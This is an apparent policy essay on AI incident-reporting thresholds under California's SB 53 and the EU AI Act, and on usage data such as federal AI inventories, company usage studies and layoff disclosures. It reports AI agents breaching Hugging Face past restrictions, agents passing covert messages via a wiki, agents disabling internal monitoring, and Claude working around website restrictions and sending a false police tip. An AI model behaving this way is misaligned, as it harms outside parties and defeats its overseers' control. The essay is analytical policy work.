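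No one was injured, and nobody reported damage near $1 billion. That left only SB 53's category for deception, which has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met them all. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available, without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, so the breach arguably met the condition that excludes tests designed to provoke it. The condition about catastrophic risk would have been the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases that risk a little.

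California agreed that the breach did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to such a test is that a developer must decide whether a model was deceptive, and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, before it knows whether to report. An investigation after the report should settle those questions.

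The outcome was different in the EU, where OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. According to TNW, one reason is that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. A developer could therefore run its most powerful model for months, with fewer safeguards than the public version, before the reporting duty covered it.

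In a second case, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months they wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. The Commission later said that OpenAI had filed a report, but did not say when. Since the Act's standard is "without undue delay", outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met it. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any harm, so neither of the code's deadlines clearly applied. A Commission spokesperson said that reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, which suggests that the Commission reads them.

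### From a request for regulation to a lawsuit

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security standards. He also quotes a suspicion that these requirements would burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI, which had already paid for such safeguards. Even if that is true, the proposal addresses a real weakness, because every deadline in these laws starts when somebody notices the incident, and a company that doesn't monitor its models will notice fewer incidents.

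State lawyers meanwhile used powers they already had. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* lists a letter from 15 state attorneys general on 3 August telling OpenAI to preserve its records, a subpoena from Alabama on 20 August, and one from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 30 September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance and misled people about its safety. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. Boone does not mention a failure to file a report under SB 53, which is what one would expect if no report was due.

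Even so, much of the dispute is about what OpenAI disclosed. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The state says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

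Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cited its October announcement that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and its November research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that disclosures can be used this way. American hospitals had the same fear about their error reports, so Congress protected those reports. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but this doesn't help a company that also wants to explain an incident openly.

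Those disabled monitors look closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face breach does, because a model defeated its developer's oversight in ordinary use. OpenAI would still have had to report the episode only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, so the public can't find out whether OpenAI filed one.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting proposals, released two days after Bonta's lawsuit, call for wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The announcement gives no new threshold for reports. The proposals are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes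 office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### Anthropic's voluntary disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described incidents that probably fell below all of these thresholds. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

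In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

No law appears to have required Anthropic to tell anyone. The false tip injured nobody, and the model had not deceived Anthropic in order to escape its controls. Had SB 53 applied, its 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered the tip, so the law would have shortened only the delay after discovery. The police might have wanted to hear within hours, because a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time, but SB 53 requires developers to report to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the organisation affected.

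Anthropic's disclosure shows that companies will sometimes report incidents below the legal threshold, but it is weak evidence that they will do so regularly, because Anthropic chose the timing, examples and wording, and Congress, several states and the press were all looking for such cases at the time.

### Where to set the threshold

Governments that favor a low reporting threshold mostly want to learn about dangers before they cause harm. If developers report only deaths and billion-dollar losses, officials will learn little that isn't already in the news. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report anything likely to change the public's understanding of the risks, such as a failed safeguard or unexpected abilities in biology or hacking. They would also require reports of stolen model weights and loss of control, even when nobody was hurt.

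They also observe that a short form makes a low threshold more reasonable. California's form takes minutes to complete, but hardly any event will reach its reporting threshold, so the high threshold saves developers very little work and leaves the state with very little information. After the Hugging Face breach, experts wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long the intrusion lasted before OpenAI noticed, and whether there had been earlier signs. A date and a "short and plain statement" would answer none of these questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the incident is over, with officials able to ask questions. For less urgent events, companies could send periodic summaries.

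One argument for a high threshold is that a low one could bring in too many reports. The governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments, while Dempsey cites an estimate of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour across the large developers. An office that received tens of thousands of reports a year would need far more staff to find the important ones. The FDA had the same problem with drug companies' paper reports and left many out of its database. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that California still has to decide, among other things, how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

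Suppose a developer records 2,000 unintended actions by its models in a year. Twenty of these affect somebody else's computer system, and none injures anyone.

| What the developer must report | Reports a year | Work at 17 hours a report |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries only | 0 | None |
| Actions that affect an outsider's system | 20 | 340 hours |
| Every unintended action | 2,000 | 34,000 hours |

The numbers of actions are invented, but a drug company does spend roughly 17 hours on a case. At that rate, reporting everything would take 17 people working full-time, while reporting only the effects on outsiders would take one person about two months. With a form like California's, the sender might be able to manage even 2,000 reports, but the state would still have to read them.

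A low threshold could also give developers a reason to monitor less, because they would have to report whatever they detect. The incentive would be stronger if each report could end up in a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem when a duty depends on a risk assessment, because a company can avoid the duty by doing the assessment badly. They propose minimum requirements for the assessment. OpenAI's proposal for compulsory monitoring would similarly set a minimum for detecting incidents. Johnson reports testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, so the quality of this monitoring would matter a great deal.

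Companies also need to know in advance whether an event counts. Deception by a machine is harder to recognise than an injury, so California's category for deception gives developers the most room to decide that they needn't report. A rule that covered any unauthorised action on somebody else's system would be much clearer. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki and the false tip to the police without anyone having to decide what the model intended. It would not cover the agents that switched off OpenAI's internal monitoring, which would need a separate rule.

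Such a rule would also be easier to enforce, because outsiders often notice these events too, as they do with exploited software flaws. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, and outside researchers found the wiki. When a model misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, the regulator depends on inspections, subpoenas or an employee who decides to use the portal to find out.

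## Reporting how AI is used

Even if every developer obeyed the new reporting laws, the number of incident reports would not be enough to tell whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous, because it also rises when more people use AI or when journalists and officials look harder for harm. Usage reporting, or regular reports on who uses AI systems, for what and how much, would help separate these causes. Governments, companies and scientific journals already collect some of this information, mostly for other purposes.

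### What a count of reports contains

The expected number of reports is a product of three quantities:

```
reports = amount of use × harms per use × chance that a harm is reported
```

Suppose people ask a chatbot for legal advice a million times in a year. One answer in 1,000 harms somebody, and one victim in ten reports it, so there are 1,000 harms and 100 reports. The next year, use grows to five million and reports triple to 300. A newspaper could truthfully write that incidents had tripled. But if one victim in ten still reports, there were 3,000 harms, or 0.6 per 1,000 answers, so the rate of harm fell by 40%.

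That reading depends on the chance of reporting, which the example held constant.

| Chance that a harm is reported in the second year | Harms behind the 300 reports | Harms per 1,000 answers (1.0 in the first year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | 0.3 |
| 10%, as before | 3,000 | 0.6 |
| 6% | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 1.2 |

If the chance of reporting falls from 10% to 5%, perhaps because the novelty has worn off, the chatbot has become more dangerous per answer. If the chance doubles after a well-publicised lawsuit, the chatbot is more than three times safer per answer. Shifts of this size are plausible, since the studies of drug reactions found that reporting rates differed several-fold between settings. Usage figures therefore remove one of two unknowns, but an analyst still has to argue that reporting habits stayed roughly the same.

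### A method for separating use from harm

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a procedure. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database is a co-author. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: among certain people or systems exposed to a risk, how many harmful events happen in a given period? The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, preferably from an authoritative count, otherwise from a combination of partial sources or, failing that, from a range given by experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

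The two trends determine which of four classes a risk belongs to. It is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per use rises, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per use falls, though a "mitigating" risk can still hurt more people every year.

The main case study asks how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and only eight of the 14 concern individual people. No public source counts such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues pieced together an estimate:

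- OpenAI had published the number of people who used ChatGPT each week. Web-traffic shares and an estimate of the American share turned this into a figure for American users of all chatbots, about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
- OpenAI had also reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that about 60% of responses were unsatisfactory until July 2025, about 20% in the next two months, and 8% from October.

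This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024, of which roughly 2.4 million went badly, and 12 million in 2025, of which roughly 4 million did. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by a little under half, and the class is "mitigating". The paper prints the division inverted, as 3/1.7, but the result is right. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave "mitigating" a 59% weight, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

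I trust the estimate's direction more than its totals. It applies the 0.15% that OpenAI measured in late 2025 to 2024 as well, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The failure rates come from tests on deliberately difficult conversations and probably overstate failure in ordinary ones. The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every other company, although OpenAI's share of users had dropped to about 60% by the end of 2025. Google, with the second-largest share, had released no comparable figure by May 2026. Most of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, but the public data don't separate teenagers from adults or show how often the companion apps popular with teenagers respond badly.

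Driverless cars are easier to study because American companies must report certain crashes to the road-safety regulator. There were 537 matching reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Unlike the crash reports, the mileage figures come from a trade association and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and the companies would look safer if those figures were too high.

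The method fails when the people who cause the harm hide their use of AI. For cyberattacks on large banks and for deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support any class.

### Lists that governments must keep

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sends agencies a questionnaire and publishes the combined answers. Each entry is a "use case", such as a model that picks out disability claims for quick approval. The agency describes its purpose, output and stage of development, and decides whether the output could significantly affect people's rights or safety. If it could, and the system is in use, the agency must also answer questions about testing,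 monitoring, staff training and appeals.

| Inventory | Entries | Fields in the public file |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

These counts come from Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. The growth rate is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757, while FedScoop gives nearly 70%, which matches a starting point of 2,133. The 1,757 figure probably comes from an earlier release of the 2024 list. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About 9% had been retired, and the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

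The inventory is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. A chatbot that 40,000 employees open every day takes up one row, and so does a model that one laboratory runs once a month. The most common tools don't get a row at all. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) describes listing every use of off-the-shelf software as "impracticable", so each agency fills in one combined form instead. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot on that form, which doesn't cover the data or oversight involved in each use.

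Auditors have found many gaps in the answers. GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that 15 agencies add required information to their lists. Das and colleagues had difficulty following individual systems from year to year because the entries have no lasting identifier, a problem that CVE numbers solved for software flaws. They matched 1,332 entries between the 2024 and 2025 lists, partly by comparing titles and descriptions.

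Agencies classed 272 of the matched systems as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and 44 of these were no longer in the top class in 2025. That exempted them from the questions about impact, monitoring and appeals. Twenty-eight of the 44 moved to the lowest class, which requires no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18 of them. Agencies had to justify putting a system in the intermediate class, and the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries there.

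Some answers also disappeared between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' diagnoses, laboratory results, race, age and socioeconomic status, among other data. In 2025 it left those questions blank. The Justice Department, by contrast, answered many questions it had previously skipped. Overall, agencies left fewer required answers blank, but the new answers were often generic.

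Agency staff compile the lists of AI uses, which benefit OMB, Congress, researchers and the public. Agencies get little back, and OMB publishes the lists even when entries are blank. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a drug company's report if it is in the wrong format.

### Figures that companies choose to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI can directly measure how people use their models, because every conversation passes through their computers. Both have published studies in which a language model sorts conversations by subject, so that employees don't have to read them.

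The Anthropic Economic Index began in February 2025 with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, in which Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with Claude to tasks in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. About 37% of the conversations involved computing and mathematical work. In OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming.

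Claude was popular with programmers, but the gap also comes partly from how the two studies counted. Anthropic's catalogue contains only things people do for a living, while OpenAI counted everything, and roughly seven in ten ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work. As a share of ChatGPT's work messages alone, programming would be about 15% at most. Anthropic also counted conversations, while OpenAI counted messages. If someone has one coding session of 60 messages and asks three single questions about other things in separate conversations, coding makes up 25% of their conversations but 95% of their messages. Both studies covered personal accounts, so they missed much of the use inside companies. Later editions of the Anthropic index added business customers who connect their own software to Claude.

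The larger problem for interpreting incident reports is that usage shares don't show total use. OpenAI's study gave totals of about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, but Anthropic's index gave percentages without the number of conversations behind them. If reported incidents involving Claude doubled, outsiders could not use the index to tell whether use had doubled too.

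These studies are fairly cheap for the companies, which already hold the data and have the software to sort it. The companies get publicity and some influence over the debate about jobs, and they choose the categories and the date of publication. Researchers and officials get figures that only the companies can produce, but can't make them publish the ones they need. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in an account of how it had improved ChatGPT's responses, and Mengesha and colleagues could not have made their estimate without that figure.

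### Authors who say they used AI

Many scientific journals ask authors to state whether they used AI to prepare a paper. In a typical statement, Mengesha and colleagues write that language models helped with editing, formatting and code, that the research design and analysis were their own, and that they checked all the output. Such a statement takes a few minutes to write.

Hardly any papers disclose the use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, mostly one that required disclosure. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI. Use of AI writing tools grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

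Actual use is far higher than 0.1%. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared, and estimated that language models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. At that rate, about 10,000 of He and Bu's papers would have involved AI, and fewer than one in 100 of those said so. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different fields and some publishers don't require authors to declare help with copy-editing.

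The author bears the whole burden of reporting AI use, which is mostly the risk that editors and reviewers will think less of the paper. Readers and people who study how AI is changing science benefit. An editor usually can't prove that an author used AI, since unusual vocabulary is evidence of AI use across thousands of papers but not in any particular one. Doctors who don't report drug reactions are in a similar position.

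### Layoff notices and proposals for a common format

Large employers in the United States generally have to give notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed and, if so, which technology. According to the National Law Review (2026), more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so and none ticked the box. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that still no notice had cited AI by December.

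Meanwhile, Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, attributed 142,393 cuts nationwide to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. The figures cover different places and may use different definitions, so they don't prove that New York's employers answered falsely. But an employer that ticks the box gets bad publicity and perhaps questions from a union, and the state can't easily show that an unticked box is wrong. An employment lawyer whom Giella quotes thinks that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains what counts and whether employers must answer.

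Lawmakers have nevertheless proposed or passed several similar schemes.

| Scheme | Status | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Employers that file layoff notices | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technology |
| California, SB 951 | From July 2027 | Employers that plan mass layoffs | Whether AI is responsible |
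| New York, AI Labor Information Act | Passed, with a decision by the governor due by the end of 2026 | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Yearly figures for jobs and hours lost or added because of AI, and posts left unfilled |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in Congress | Companies and federal agencies | Job cuts, new hires, retraining and unfilled posts due to AI |
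| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Bill in Congress | Employers | AI's part in mass layoffs, plus voluntary data on adoption |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Bill in Congress | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | How use divides among tasks, places and age groups |

New York's AI Labor Information Act would require the most information. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists fields including the business reasons for using AI and how people oversee it. The first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Employers would pay for the record-keeping, and the state's Labor Department would publish totals by industry, region and business size. Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) mentions a fine of $500 a day and one senator's objection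 that it is unclear what counts as an impact of AI.

The objection is serious. Suppose a firm with 60 office staff buys an AI tool, loses two customers and doesn't replace three people who leave. It could honestly report three posts lost to AI, or none. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a witness at a Senate hearing on the PREPARE Act asked Congress to standardise the definitions "so that we compare apples to apples". The fine would get employers to file reports, but wouldn't make their answers comparable.

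The US Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), introduced that April, comes closest to a common format for reporting AI usage. It would give the Labor Department 180 days to issue standard formats and task categories, though companies wouldn't have to follow them. Companies could submit only data that was at least 91 days old and not confidential under their contracts. The department would publish combined figures without naming any company, and agencies could not treat a company worse for not taking part. Supporters include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since they could use the bill to shape a national standard at little risk.

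The bill would solve the problem of mismatched categories if the largest companies took part, which is plausible because they support it. It would help people who study incidents much less. Its main fields give each task's share of use, not the total amount, and the published data would hide which company's model people were using. A researcher might learn that health questions made up 6% of AI use in Ohio, but couldn't tell how many conversations that was or calculate any one company's incident rate.
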